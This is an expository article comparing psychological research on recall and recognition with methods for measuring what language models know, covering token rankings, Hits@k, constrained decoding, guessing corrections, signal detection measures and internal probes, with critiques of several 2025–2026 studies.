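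Ozubko and colleagues also found that people can produce a studied word without remembering that they studied it. Their students saw 24 words and then, on each of 48 trials, produced a word and immediately said whether it was from the list. Students given strongly associated words as cues said that 22% of the studied words they produced were not from the list. Without cues, the figure was 7%, and most students never made this mistake. Students produced just as many studied words when they weren't asked whether each word was from the list. People probably get credit on ordinary cued-recall tests for some words they don't remember seeing.

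Many of these may be lucky associations, because people who had seen no list still produced the right word from the cues 58% of the time. The category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment prompted the list words far less often, so lucky associations are a much smaller problem there.

### Preparing for one test or the other

Tversky showed that people also store different things depending on which test they expect. She showed students 30 line drawings of everyday objects with their names, for two seconds each. In the recognition test, every drawing appeared beside a lure with the same name, so remembering the name did not help. The lure for an umbrella was the same umbrella facing another way, a different umbrella, or one with different details.

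In her second experiment, one group expected a recall test and was advised to look for connections between the objects, while the other expected a recognition test. Both groups then took both tests. The figures in the last column are corrected for guessing with the method Standing used for his photographs.

| Test that students expected | Objects recalled (median) | Right choices (median) | Drawings recognised after correction |
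|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Recognition | 12 | 26 | 22 |

Students who expected recognition did much better at recognition, as usual. Students who expected recall named 18.5 objects but, after the correction, could recognise only about 10 of the drawings. The two tests required remembering different things, since a student could name an umbrella without remembering which way it faced. But the same is true of many comparisons between recall and recognition, including those in which recognition scores are much higher.

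In Tversky's first two experiments, whether a student could recall an object barely predicted whether she would choose the right drawing of it (the average correlation was 0.06). The advice to look for connections helped more when students received it before seeing the drawings (48% recalled) than only afterwards (40%), so much of its effect was on what they stored.

### What a comparison with models can borrow

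The two-stage account has a counterpart in language models, where the model samples candidate answers and then it, or something else, judges them. Judging isn't necessarily easier than producing an answer, even though it is only one of the two steps. Muter's students came up with "Cooper" after failing to recognize it on the sheet, and a model that fails to verify an answer may likewise still be able to produce it from a different prompt.

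To compare the two abilities, an evaluator should therefore keep the cues as similar as possible, using the whole original question in the verification test and adding only the proposed answer. Otherwise a difference between the scores may come from the wording. Even with the question held fixed, only an experiment can show whether a given model verifies better than it produces. Tulving's claim that recall can't beat recognition when the cues are identical was about people, and it assumed that they use the same memory in both tests.

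The choice of lures matters at least as much. Gemma could probably choose correctly between Volvo and a chocolate company as the maker of the Volvo B58. Choosing between Volvo and BMW would probably be harder, because Gemma originally ranked BMW above Volvo. Standing's random photographs and Tversky's near-identical umbrellas are both recognition tests, but they give opposite impressions of how much people remember. A verification score means little unless the evaluator reports which wrong answers the model had to reject.

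## Correct answers that rank below first place

Gemma ranked "BMW" above "Volvo" as whole answers. A model's probabilities also rank single tokens, and the right answer can place differently in each ranking.

### The next token and the whole answer

Suppose a question asks for a person's name, and the model has these probabilities for the two tokens of its reply:

| First token | Probability | Likeliest next token | Probability | Whole answer |
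|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.40 | Smith | 0.55 | 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 |
| Mary | 0.35 | Jones | 0.90 | 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315 |

Other first names share the remaining 0.25, so nobody with one of those names can have more than that, and no John other than John Smith can have more than 0.18. "Mary Jones" is the most probable answer, but greedy decoding misses it because it takes "John" and then "Smith", just as it missed "Boston" in the example with New York.

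If Mary Jones is the right answer, the evaluator marks the model wrong even though that answer ranks first, because its first token, "Mary", ranks second. A wider search, such as beam search, would fix this by carrying several partial answers forward at each step. With two, it would keep both "John" and "Mary" and then compare John Smith (0.22) with Mary Jones (0.315). But if John Smith is the right answer, greedy decoding gets the question right with the second-ranked answer, and the wider search gets it wrong.

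Token ranks require much less computation, because one step ranks every possible first token. However, different answers can share a first token. "Mary" could begin Mary Jones or any other Mary's name, so a high rank for "Mary" doesn't guarantee a high rank for the right name. Ranking whole answers avoids that problem but requires the evaluator to score each candidate separately. It also tends to put long answers lower, because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1.

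### Looking at the top five tokens

The best-known figures on high-ranking correct answers are about tokens. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Tao and colleagues tested nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their questions came from DBpedia, a collection of general facts drawn from Wikipedia, and from IMDB and GoodReads, which cover films and books. They divided the people, places and other entities in each collection into a head, a torso and a tail by popularity, with the head containing the top 10%.

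The prompt instructed the model to answer in as few words as possible and to say "unsure" if it didn't know. It included two example questions: the capital of China, answered "Beijing", and the capital of Wernythedia, a made-up country, answered "unsure".

For each question, the researchers looked at the k most probable tokens and checked whether any of them matched the right answer by their rule of three shared consecutive characters. Their measure is the share of questions with a match:

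Hits@k = (questions with a match among the top k tokens) / (all questions)

Tao and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% on DBpedia at k = 1 and 57.9% at k = 5. The second figure doesn't fit their detailed results at k = 5, which are 48.3% for the head, 42.4% for the torso and 36.9% for the tail. No average of these can reach 57.9%. The detailed figures are safer to use, and they still show a large rise.

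| Llama 3 8B on DBpedia | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer correct | 9.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| Match in top 5 tokens | 48.3% | 42.4% | 36.9% |
| Match in top 10 | 61.3% | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| Match in top 50 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 76.6% |
| Match in top 100 | 90.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% |

The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the top 100 make up less than a thousandth of it. The first row is marked more strictly than the others, because the model has to write out the answer and can't get credit for a matching token. That is probably why greedy accuracy is lower than the 17.2% for k = 1.

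Greedy accuracy falls by almost half from the head to the tail, while the match rate in the top 100 tokens barely changes. Tao and colleagues take this to mean that models often retain facts about obscure subjects but fail to express them. They also found that the two measures rank models differently. On the head of DBpedia, Mistral 7B gave more correct greedy answers than Llama 3 8B (16.5% against 9.8%) but had fewer matches in its top 100 tokens (73.8% against 90.5%). The two measures clearly capture different things, but these results don't establish whether a match shows knowledge.

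A high rank also doesn't show why the right answer missed first place. A cautious reply such as "unsure" may have come first. The model may have split its probability for the right answer among several wordings. Or it may have given a wrong answer more probability. An evaluator would need to handle each case differently.

### When "unsure" comes first

If "unsure" is the most probable reply and "Olympia" is second, "Olympia" is still the most probable actual answer. Its rank depends on the prompt, which offered "unsure" as an option. Psychologists studying repeated recall faced the same problem when students didn't write down words they doubted, and dealt with it by changing how willing people were to guess.

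Tao and colleagues did something similar to the models. When a model replied "unsure", they went through its top k tokens and discarded any that began with "uns", were empty, had fewer than three characters or contained only very common words. They added the most probable remaining token to the prompt, let the model continue, and marked the finished answer.

On DBpedia, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 9.8% to 13.6% in the head, from 7.3% to 10.5% in the torso and from 5.1% to 7.6% in the tail. Llama 3 70B gained the most, going from 11.2% to 23.0% in the head. Mistral 7B hardly changed (16.5% to 16.7%). On the most popular films in IMDB, Llama 3 8B gained 0.6 points and Llama 2 70B gained nothing.

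These gains are far smaller than the rise in Hits@k, partly because Hits@k gives credit if any of the five tokens matches. The filter has to choose one of them without knowing the right answer, and the model then has to complete it correctly. The filter also leaves ordinary wrong answers unchanged. If a model says "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington state, the filter keeps that answer, but Hits@5 still counts "Olympia" in third place. The filter measures how much an evaluator recovers by overriding the model's caution and taking its best guess, which is a few points for most of these models.

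More than half of Llama 3 8B's replies on DBpedia were uninformative, meaning "unsure", an empty reply or a repeated string. If the filter could act on all of these, its gain of 3.8 points means that fewer than one in thirteen became correct. Most of the rest presumably became wrong answers, which would be worse for a user who prefers "unsure" to a false name. Tao and colleagues describe the filter as a way to analyse models, not something to deploy.

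### One answer in several wordings

Suppose someone asks a model which French football club Lionel Messi played for. The model gives "Marseille" a probability of 0.30, "PSG" 0.24, "Paris Saint-Germain" 0.20 and "Paris SG" 0.06. "Marseille" ranks first, but the other three answers all name the correct club, and their probabilities add up to 0.50. If the evaluator sampled an answer from these probabilities and accepted any of the three names, the model would be right half the time, whereas greedy decoding always picks "Marseille" and so is always wrong.

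Ranking answers by their first token helps only partly. It combines "Paris Saint-Germain" and "Paris SG", which both begin with "Paris", but leaves out "PSG". It also counts "Paris FC", which is a different club. The direct remedy is to add the probabilities of all wordings of each answer, but the evaluator must know which wordings mean the same thing.

Wording can also cause problems when an answer is marked. A model asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of replied that it was made from marble. The answer key had "Tuckahoe marble", so an exact comparison marks the reply wrong. The model's first answer was acceptable, though less specific, and the marking was too strict, so this case doesn't involve a lower-ranked answer.

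The marble example comes from El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*. They suspected that many answers marked wrong were right answers in an unexpected form. Looser matching doesn't reliably fix this. In one of their examples, the expected answer for the owner of a Paris metro station is "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)", and the wrong answer "Paris" resembles it more closely than the right answer "RATP Group" does.

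Instead, they restricted the model to a list of candidate answers. The list for each question contained every answer that occurs with that type of question in a database, such as every language for a question about a television programme's language. Each candidate appeared in only one form, usually its Wikipedia title. The model could write only tokens that continued one of these names, plus a special separator token that let it give several answers. The researchers did not retrain the models, so the method changes only which of their probabilities count.

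They scored the replies with F1, which combines precision (the share of the given answers that are right) with recall (here, the share of the right answers that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the paper's example, the correct answer to a question about Messi's teams is Argentina, Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain and Inter Miami. A model that lists the three clubs but names Spain instead of Argentina gets 75% for precision, recall and F1.

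El Hamdani and colleagues wrote 19,137 questions from the YAGO database and tested eleven open models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 32.3% when it could write anything and 46.0% under the constraint. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20.8% to 33.0%, slightly above the 70B model's unconstrained score.

Those gains can't all come from wording, because the short lists also rule out many wrong answers. The researchers checked this by replacing them with one list of 3.6 million names, which still determines how an answer is worded but rules out far fewer wrong answers.

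| F1 on the YAGO questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20.8% | 32.3% |
| One list of 3.6 million names | 29.1% | 35.8% |
| Short list for each type of question | 33.0% | 46.0% |

The long list accounts for 3.5 of the 13.7 points gained by the larger model (about a quarter) and 8.3 of the 12.2 gained by the smaller one (about two-thirds). Even some of these points have little to do with wording, because the constraint stops a model from adding explanations, as one did when it replied that the original broadcaster of *Doom Patrol* was "DC Universe and later HBO Max".

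The short lists work like the category names that Tulving and Pearlstone gave their students, except that they contain the answer. They move the question part of the way from recall towards recognition, with every other name on the list as a lure. In one example, the list changed the answer itself and not just its wording. Asked for the language of an Indian television series, the unconstrained model answered "Punjabi" and the constrained one answered "Hindi", which was right. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question scores only 5.1%, so much of the constrained model's accuracy must come from the model rather than the lists.

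The method also doesn't add together the probabilities of an answer's different wordings. If the list for the Messi question had only "Marseille" and "Paris Saint-Germain", blocking "PSG" would raise the probabilities of both in proportion, and "Marseille" would stay ahead. So the result is good evidence that strict marking and free wording lower a model's score, but much weaker evidence that right answers miss first place because their probability is split between wordings.

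### When a wrong answer comes first

When asked about the Volvo B58, Gemma gave the wrong answer, "BMW", more probability than the correct one, "Volvo". We can rule out the other explanations for this error. "BMW" had a probability of 0.761, which leaves 0.239 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to different wordings of "Volvo", "BMW" would still be more than three times as probable. "Unsure" wasn't the top reply either, and a wider search wouldn't find a more probable answer because "BMW" already has more than half of the total.

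An evaluator can apply the same checks to other questions by adding up the probabilities of each answer's different wordings, removing "unsure" and searching more widely for the most probable answer. If a wrong answer still ranks first, decoding that finds the model's top choice will return that wrong answer. The evaluator then needs something outside the ranking to identify the right answer, or a different prompt that changes the ranking.

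Search failures like the one with "Mary Jones" are a separate problem. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) looked for one directly. They gave models a puzzle about when two trains meet and compared the probability of the greedy answer with that of a correct solution they had written themselves. A higher probability for their solution would mean that greedy decoding had missed a more probable answer.

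They measured this in log probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains that a log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. It is never above 0, and a value closer to 0 means a higher probability. Adding the log probabilities of tokens is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, which is convenient for long answers. "Mary Jones" has a log probability of about −1.16 and "John Smith" about −1.51.

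Ma and Liu give figures only for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Its greedy answer had a log-probability of −32.84, and the supplied solution had one of −52.63. The model's own answer was therefore hundreds of millions of times more probable, so the test showed no sign of a search failure.

The test was very limited, using one puzzle that the model had already solved correctly, so there was no wrong answer for a better one to beat. The two numbers also come from different prompts. Ma and Liu scored their own solution by showing it to the model and asking it to rewrite or verify it, which measures how likely the model is to repeat the text on request rather than to write it in reply to the puzzle. Two long solutions in different words will also differ greatly in probability, even if both are right. Ma and Liu ask readers to interpret the result narrowly and expect that harder tasks would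 show a gap. The result does suggest that greedy decoding isn't always the problem, but it has no bearing on cases like the Volvo B58, where the search works and the top answer is wrong.

### What outsiders can see of the ranking

The models in the studies by Tao et al. and El Hamdani et al. date from 2023 and 2024, and anyone can download them and read every probability. The companies behind today's leading closed models show outsiders very few of these probabilities.

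OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without log probabilities or a choice of temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, mentions no change. The restriction is tied to reasoning, the text a model generates before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they have switched reasoning off. Developers can switch it off in some of the cheaper models, such as GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra. So an outsider may still be able to see part of a weaker model's token ranking, but with reasoning switched off, which weakens the model further.

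The situation at Google is similar. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread about previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, developers have posted Google's error message, "Logprobs is not supported for this model". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another developer reports getting no log probabilities from Gemini 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Anthropic's table for developers who use OpenAI's software with Claude lists requests for log probabilities as ignored.

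Outsiders have also lost a way to test lower-ranked answers. The filter for "unsure" relies on prefilling, which means writing the first token of the answer and letting the model continue. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that both models reject prefilled answers, and Google has disallowed them since Gemini 3.6 Flash, so an evaluator can't start these models' replies with "Mary" to see whether "Jones" follows.

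Reasoning makes the ranking harder to define even for someone who can see everything. A reasoning model's final answer depends on the text it wrote beforehand, so its overall probability is a sum over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

A single run shows only one term of this sum. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be BMW", the next token will almost certainly be "BMW", and "Volvo" may not rank near the top. In another run, the model might have reached "Volvo" with equal confidence. The practical way to estimate the ranking of final answers is to run the model many times and count how often each answer appears.

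Outsiders can't request greedy decoding from the leading closed models, so it can't be the usual way to test them. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, requires customers to set the temperature to 1.0 or omit it, according to its page *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic tells developers to omit the setting for Claude Fable 5.2. Google ignores it from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards and plans to reject it in later models. Evaluators who run open models themselves can still choose greedy decoding, including for reasoning models.

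For closed models, a top-one score comes from a random draw. In the example with two names, greedy decoding never produces "Mary Jones", but a single sample at a temperature of 1 has a 31.5% chance of doing so. An evaluator who averages over many runs gives right answers credit in proportion to their probability, wherever they rank. "Volvo" would add about a hundredth of a point to Gemma's score on the B58 question. Sampling can also give a lower score than greedy decoding when the right answer ranks first. If that answer has a probability of 0.4, it gets only 0.4 on average, but it would get full marks if greedy decoding found it.

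## When a correct candidate counts as knowledge

Suppose a man knows the names of the fifty US states and nothing else about them. If he is asked which state a town is in, he can only guess at random, and he is right 2% of the time. If he makes 100 independent guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87. If he never repeats a state, fifty guesses are certain to include the answer. If he instead ranks all fifty states at random, the right one will be in his top five 10% of the time, and an evaluator who looked only at those cases might conclude that he almost knew the answer.

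A list of every possible answer contains the right one, even if its writer knows nothing about the question. So a right answer on a list is evidence of knowledge only if a writer without that knowledge would have been less likely to include it.

Recognition tests need lures for the same reason. If a tester shows a woman twenty words from a list she studied and asks whether each was on it, she can get full marks by saying yes every time. The tester can learn something from her answers only if some of the words are new.

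### Correcting for guesses

On a multiple-choice test, the simplest allowance for luck supposes that people either know an answer or guess evenly among the options. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, write the chance of a right answer as

p = k + (1 − k) / n

where k is the share of answers a person knows and n is the number of options. If someone gets 70% right with four options, k is 0.60. She knew 60 answers out of 100, guessed the other 40 and got a quarter of those right. Examiners can get the same result by subtracting a fraction of the wrong answers from the right ones:

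corrected score = right − wrong / (n − 1) = 70 − 30/3 = 60

Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace this formula to a 1924 paper by Holzinger. With two options, it becomes the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, which is how Standing estimated how many photographs his students had retained.

The same correction works for models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gave Llama 3 8B 2,000 trivia questions with four options each. The version without instruction training chose correctly 80.4% of the time, or about 74% after the correction. On 5,000 questions from the same source, the model wrote the right answer 59% of the time at a low temperature. Some of that difference comes from marking errors, because a manual check showed that the automatic marker had rejected many right answers.

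Kanzow and colleagues point out, though, that most people have partial knowledge and make informed guesses, rather than either knowing the answer or guessing blindly. Someone who can always rule out two of the four options, and then tosses a coin, gets 50% right. The formula estimates that she knows a third of the answers, although she isn't sure of any. The formula can also underestimate knowledge. If a model always picks a tempting wrong option, as Gemma might if "BMW" were among the options for the Volvo B58, it scores worse than a blind guesser and its corrected score is negative.

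When every model answers every question, the correction only rescales the scores, so it never changes which of two models scores higher. It does matter for claims about how much knowledge a model has.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for saying yes

In a recognition test, some people say "yes" more readily than others, which affects their scores even if they remember equally well. Signal detection theory separates memory from this willingness to say "yes". *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* explains that the theory treats each test item as producing a memory signal of some strength. Old items produce stronger signals than new ones on average, but the two ranges overlap. A person says "yes" whenever the signal exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

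Sensitivity is the distance between the average signals for old and new items, measured in standard deviations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas for sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate, the share of old items that the person calls old. FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of new items that the person calls old. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

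Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 100 old words and 100 new ones. Anna says "old" to 84 of the old words and 16 of the new ones. Ben says "old" to 98 of the old words and 50 of the new ones. Anna is right 84% of the time and Ben 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2. Ben remembers just as well as Anna but has a lower threshold for saying "old".

Now suppose Carol says "old" to all 200 words. She is right half the time, but the tester can't infer her sensitivity from her answers, since her memory might be perfect or blank. To measure it, the tester needs graded answers, such as how confident she is that each word is old. The tester can then pair old words with new ones at random. The share of pairs in which Carol is more confident about the old word is called the AUC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms). It is 0.5 for someone who can't tell old from new and 1 for someone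 who always can, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

An AUC still depends on which wrong answers go into the comparison. Cacioli measured how well a model's own probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the AUC in every condition, by 0.07 to 0.15, while accuracy fell. For the version of Llama 3 8B without instruction training, accuracy on the trivia questions dropped from 59.2% to 33.6%. The higher temperature changed the answers and spread out their probabilities in a way that made the right and wrong ones easier to separate, even though the model hadn't learned anything.

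### Is Hits@k better than chance?

Hits@k does not correct for luck, and a candidate can easily meet its rule of three shared characters by accident. Under the rule as Tao and colleagues state it, "the", "her" and "and" would all count as correct for "Netherlands", as would "champion" for "Olympia" and "again" for "Paris Saint-Germain".

If each token had a 2% chance of matching by accident, the guesser's calculation would apply again. A list of 100 tokens would contain at least one match 87% of the time, and Llama 3 8B scored 87.1% on the least popular DBpedia entities with k at 100. The 2% is only an illustration. The true rate varies from answer to answer, and tokens on the same list aren't independent, but the example shows that a low rate of accidental matching could produce such a score. The scores on shorter lists are harder to explain this way. With five tokens, a 2% rate gives a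 match only 10% of the time, but the model scored 36.9% on the same questions.

Even the shorter lists might not reflect knowledge of the particular fact. A model that has learned only that the answer is a country will rank countries near the top. "Poland", "Finland" and "Ireland" all match "Netherlands".

Tao and colleagues do not report a simple control that would settle much of this. It would compare the list of tokens that the model produced for one question with the right answer to another question of the same kind, such as the director of a different film. Any matches must come from chance or from knowing what sort of answer to give. If these shuffled answers matched 80% of the time, a score of 87.1% would fall to about 36% after correction, since (0.871 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.36. If they matched 20% of the time, the corrected score would be about 84%.

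They argue that the measure captures latent knowledge, and not just tokens that tend to occur together, because the gap between Hits@k and accuracy appears across different domains and because the two measures rank models differently. Neither reason rules out chance. A longer list will contain more accidental matches in every domain. Chance could also change how the models rank, because they divide text into different tokens. Llama 3's vocabulary has about four times as many tokens as Llama 2's, so more of them are whole words, which are more likely to share three characters with an answer.

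The scores fit that suspicion rather well. On the most popular DBpedia entities, the top 100 tokens contained a match for 70.9% of questions with Llama 2 13B and 70.5% with Llama 2 70B. The two sizes of Llama 3 scored 90.5% and 92.1%. Tao and colleagues conclude that newer models store more facts and that bigger ones don't necessarily. But Llama 2 70B wrote almost twice as many correct answers as Llama 2 13B (16.0% against 8.4%), which is odd if they store the same number of facts. A measure that mostly reflected the vocabulary would produce the same pattern. Their filter for "unsure" is better evidence, and it recovered only a few points for most models.

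*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) counted a fact as known if the right word was among the model's top k answers. It argued that this gave a lower bound on what the model knew, because a different wording of the question might have worked better. Wording can make the score too low, but lucky guesses can also make it too high. *E-BERT* (2019) removed some questions whose answers a model could guess from names. For example, BERT, an early language model from Google, could answer that the actor Jean Marais spoke French simply because his name sounds French. The paper excluded questions that the model could answer from part of a person's name, and questions whose answer appeared in the name of the subject, such as who makes the Apple Watch.

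By that rule, they would also have removed the question about who makes the Volvo B58.

### A model that always says yes

A language model can behave like Carol. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion parameters. For each of 1,200 conclusions, they gave the model a list of premises and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid. The others were lures that differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, which usually reversed its meaning or swapped two names.

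The model answered YES to all 1,200, so it was right exactly half the time. It also answered YES to 503 more lures that the researchers had made with fixed rules.

They then looked at the raw scores behind the answers. The margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO, and the model outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero. Every margin was above zero, so the model always output YES. But in a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the higher margin 88.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.887).

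The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to predict whether the conclusion was valid. The problems came in 30 logical structures, and they always tested the probe on a structure it hadn't seen in training. Its AUC was 0.964.

The model's scores contained most of what the probe could find, but the threshold was in the wrong place. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues used the other 29 structures to choose a new threshold of about 2.93. Changing only the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

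The new threshold does bring in some outside information. The researchers could have set it at the median margin without using labelled examples, which also gave 81%, but only because they knew that half the conclusions were valid. A student who has said yes to everything might also change her answers if the teacher told her that half the statements were false. The threshold also doesn't carry over fully to other wordings of the question. Where a new wording shifted the margins by two standard deviations, the old threshold gave only 63% to 75%.

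Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 81%. The ranking of the conclusions by margin changed little, which suggests that the examples mostly moved the threshold and taught the model little about logic. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, so reasoning seems to do more than correct a threshold.

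Larger models from the same family had less to repair:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model on written answers because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin directly avoids that problem.

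Wording could also move the threshold. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), but the AUC of the margin varied much less.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why a model's answers are no better than chance. The model may be miscalibrated, meaning that the margin separates right from wrong but the threshold is in the wrong place, so changing that one number fixes the problem. The knowledge may be concealed, meaning that a probe can detect it but the margin doesn't reflect it, so moving the threshold won't help. Or there may be no knowledge to recover, in which case neither the probe nor the margin shows any.

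To check that their method could show when a model lacks knowledge, they asked the 0.6B model to judge whether an ant moving around a grid ended at a given position. Every wrong position was the right one for some other path, so the model couldn't judge from the position alone. The model again said YES every time. For paths of four to six steps, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, both close to chance. For two or three steps, it was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe, so the model had apparently worked out part of the answer, and the margin reflected only some of that.

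Villuri and colleagues use these results to challenge claims that models have hidden knowledge. In the logic task, the probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for the smallest model and only 0.008 for the 8B model. Most of what the probe found was already available from the output scores, without access to the model's internals. They suggest that researchers report hidden knowledge only when a probe also beats the margin.

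They also found that, on answers that models write themselves, a classifier using only ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, did as well as a probe or better. With strict marking of the 4B model's answers, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947, against 0.818 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can spot without looking inside the model.

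The threshold explanation doesn't apply to the work of Gekhman and colleagues, whom Villuri's team name among their targets. That work compares how a model scores right and wrong answers to the same question, and moving a threshold doesn't change which answer scores higher. The point about visible features is more worrying, although short factual answers have fewer such features than written-out conclusions. The logic results also come from artificial problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show that hidden knowledge is rare in general.

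Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, raises the opposite objection. A misplaced threshold can bring a model's answers down to chance, but it can't put the scores in the wrong order. Laubrock tested several models on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Before any training on example conversations, the open model Apertus 1.5 8B answered "False" almost every time, much as Qwen answered YES. But its d′ was −0.88, so it tended to score false statements as more true than true ones, which no threshold would fix. A probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, and so did the model's own answers after the first round of training on example conversations.

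The untrained model may have ignored the "not" and responded to whether the city and country belong together. Villuri and colleagues also saw reversals when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. In one arrangement, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which is almost perfectly reversed. Their definition of concealment assumes an uninformative margin, so a reversed margin needs its own category.

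### Right answers without the question

Part of the signal in the logic task did not come from logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still separated valid conclusions from lures with an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sounded less plausible. When a lure used the same words with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

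Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without ever seeing the question. They then tried it on questions that it hadn't trained on:

| Test | Right without the question | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 39% | 25% |
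| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 41% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question where MMLU has four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra ones. The model did slightly better with ten options than with four, even though adding lures should have made the answers harder to guess. It had apparently learned to tell the lures from the right answers.

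These results change what counts as chance. If a model gets 70% on MMLU, the usual correction for guessing gives 60%. With 39% as the baseline, it gives 51%. That is probably too harsh on most models, because Qwen3-4B had been trained to answer from the options alone. Without that training it got only 23% on MMLU-Pro this way, and a model that can see the question may not use clues in the options at all. The 39% shows what a model can score without the questions, but an evaluator can't tell from a given model's score how much it relied on those clues.

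Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of testing Qwen2.5-7B on hard mathematics problems. They checked each against whether the model solved the problem when it had to write its own answer. Their measure of agreement is 1 when two methods always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26. A stricter test, which shows the options one at a time and gives credit only if the model accepts the right one and rejects every wrong one, scored 0.43. The model got about as many problems right on this stricter test as when it wrote its own answers, but often not the same ones.

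The worst method, which scored 0.07, ranked the options by the probability the model assigned to each as a continuation of the question. The order of the candidates gave almost no indication of whether the model could solve the problem. Mathematics is hard for this method because the model normally works through several steps before answering, and here it could not. The ranking may be more informative for a question like "Who makes the Volvo B58?", which needs less working out.

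### Which standard should an evaluator use?

Researchers can mean different things when they say that a model "knows" something. Villuri and colleagues say that a model knows something to the extent that a probe can predict it from the model's internal states, and expresses it to the extent that someone can predict it from the model's answers. Other standards look only at answers or at rankings. It is useful to test all of these standards on the man who guesses states, who plainly knows nothing about where towns are, and on the model that always says YES, whose scores plainly contain some information.

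| Standard | Man who guesses states | Qwen3-0.6B on logic |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer is right | 2% | 50% |
| The right answer is on the list | 87% in 100 tries | 100% on a list of YES and NO |
| Accepts the right answer and rejects every lure | 2%, if he accepts only his own pick | 0% |
| Scores right answers above wrong ones | 50% of pairs | 88.7% of pairs |
| A probe can find the right answer | Nothing to find | 96.4% of pairs |
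| Answers are right after a correction fitted on other questions | 2% | 81% |

Checking whether the right answer appears anywhere on a list is a very poor test of knowledge, because the guesser scores 87% and Qwen gets full marks for having two possible replies. The check is useful only with a baseline, such as the shuffled answers that would test Hits@k.

The strictest standard errs in the opposite direction. Qwen scores zero because it accepts every lure, although changing one number would make it right four times out of five. Zero is still the fairest score for someone who uses the model without that change, because it answers YES whatever argument they ask it to check.

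Probing may overestimate what a model knows. As Laubrock points out, a probe shows that the model contains information, not that the model uses it. In another part of that study, simple counts of word frequencies distinguished German texts written by people from texts written by AI at least as well as the probes did. The information was in the text the model had just read, so finding it inside the model was not surprising and doesn't show that the model knew who wrote the text.

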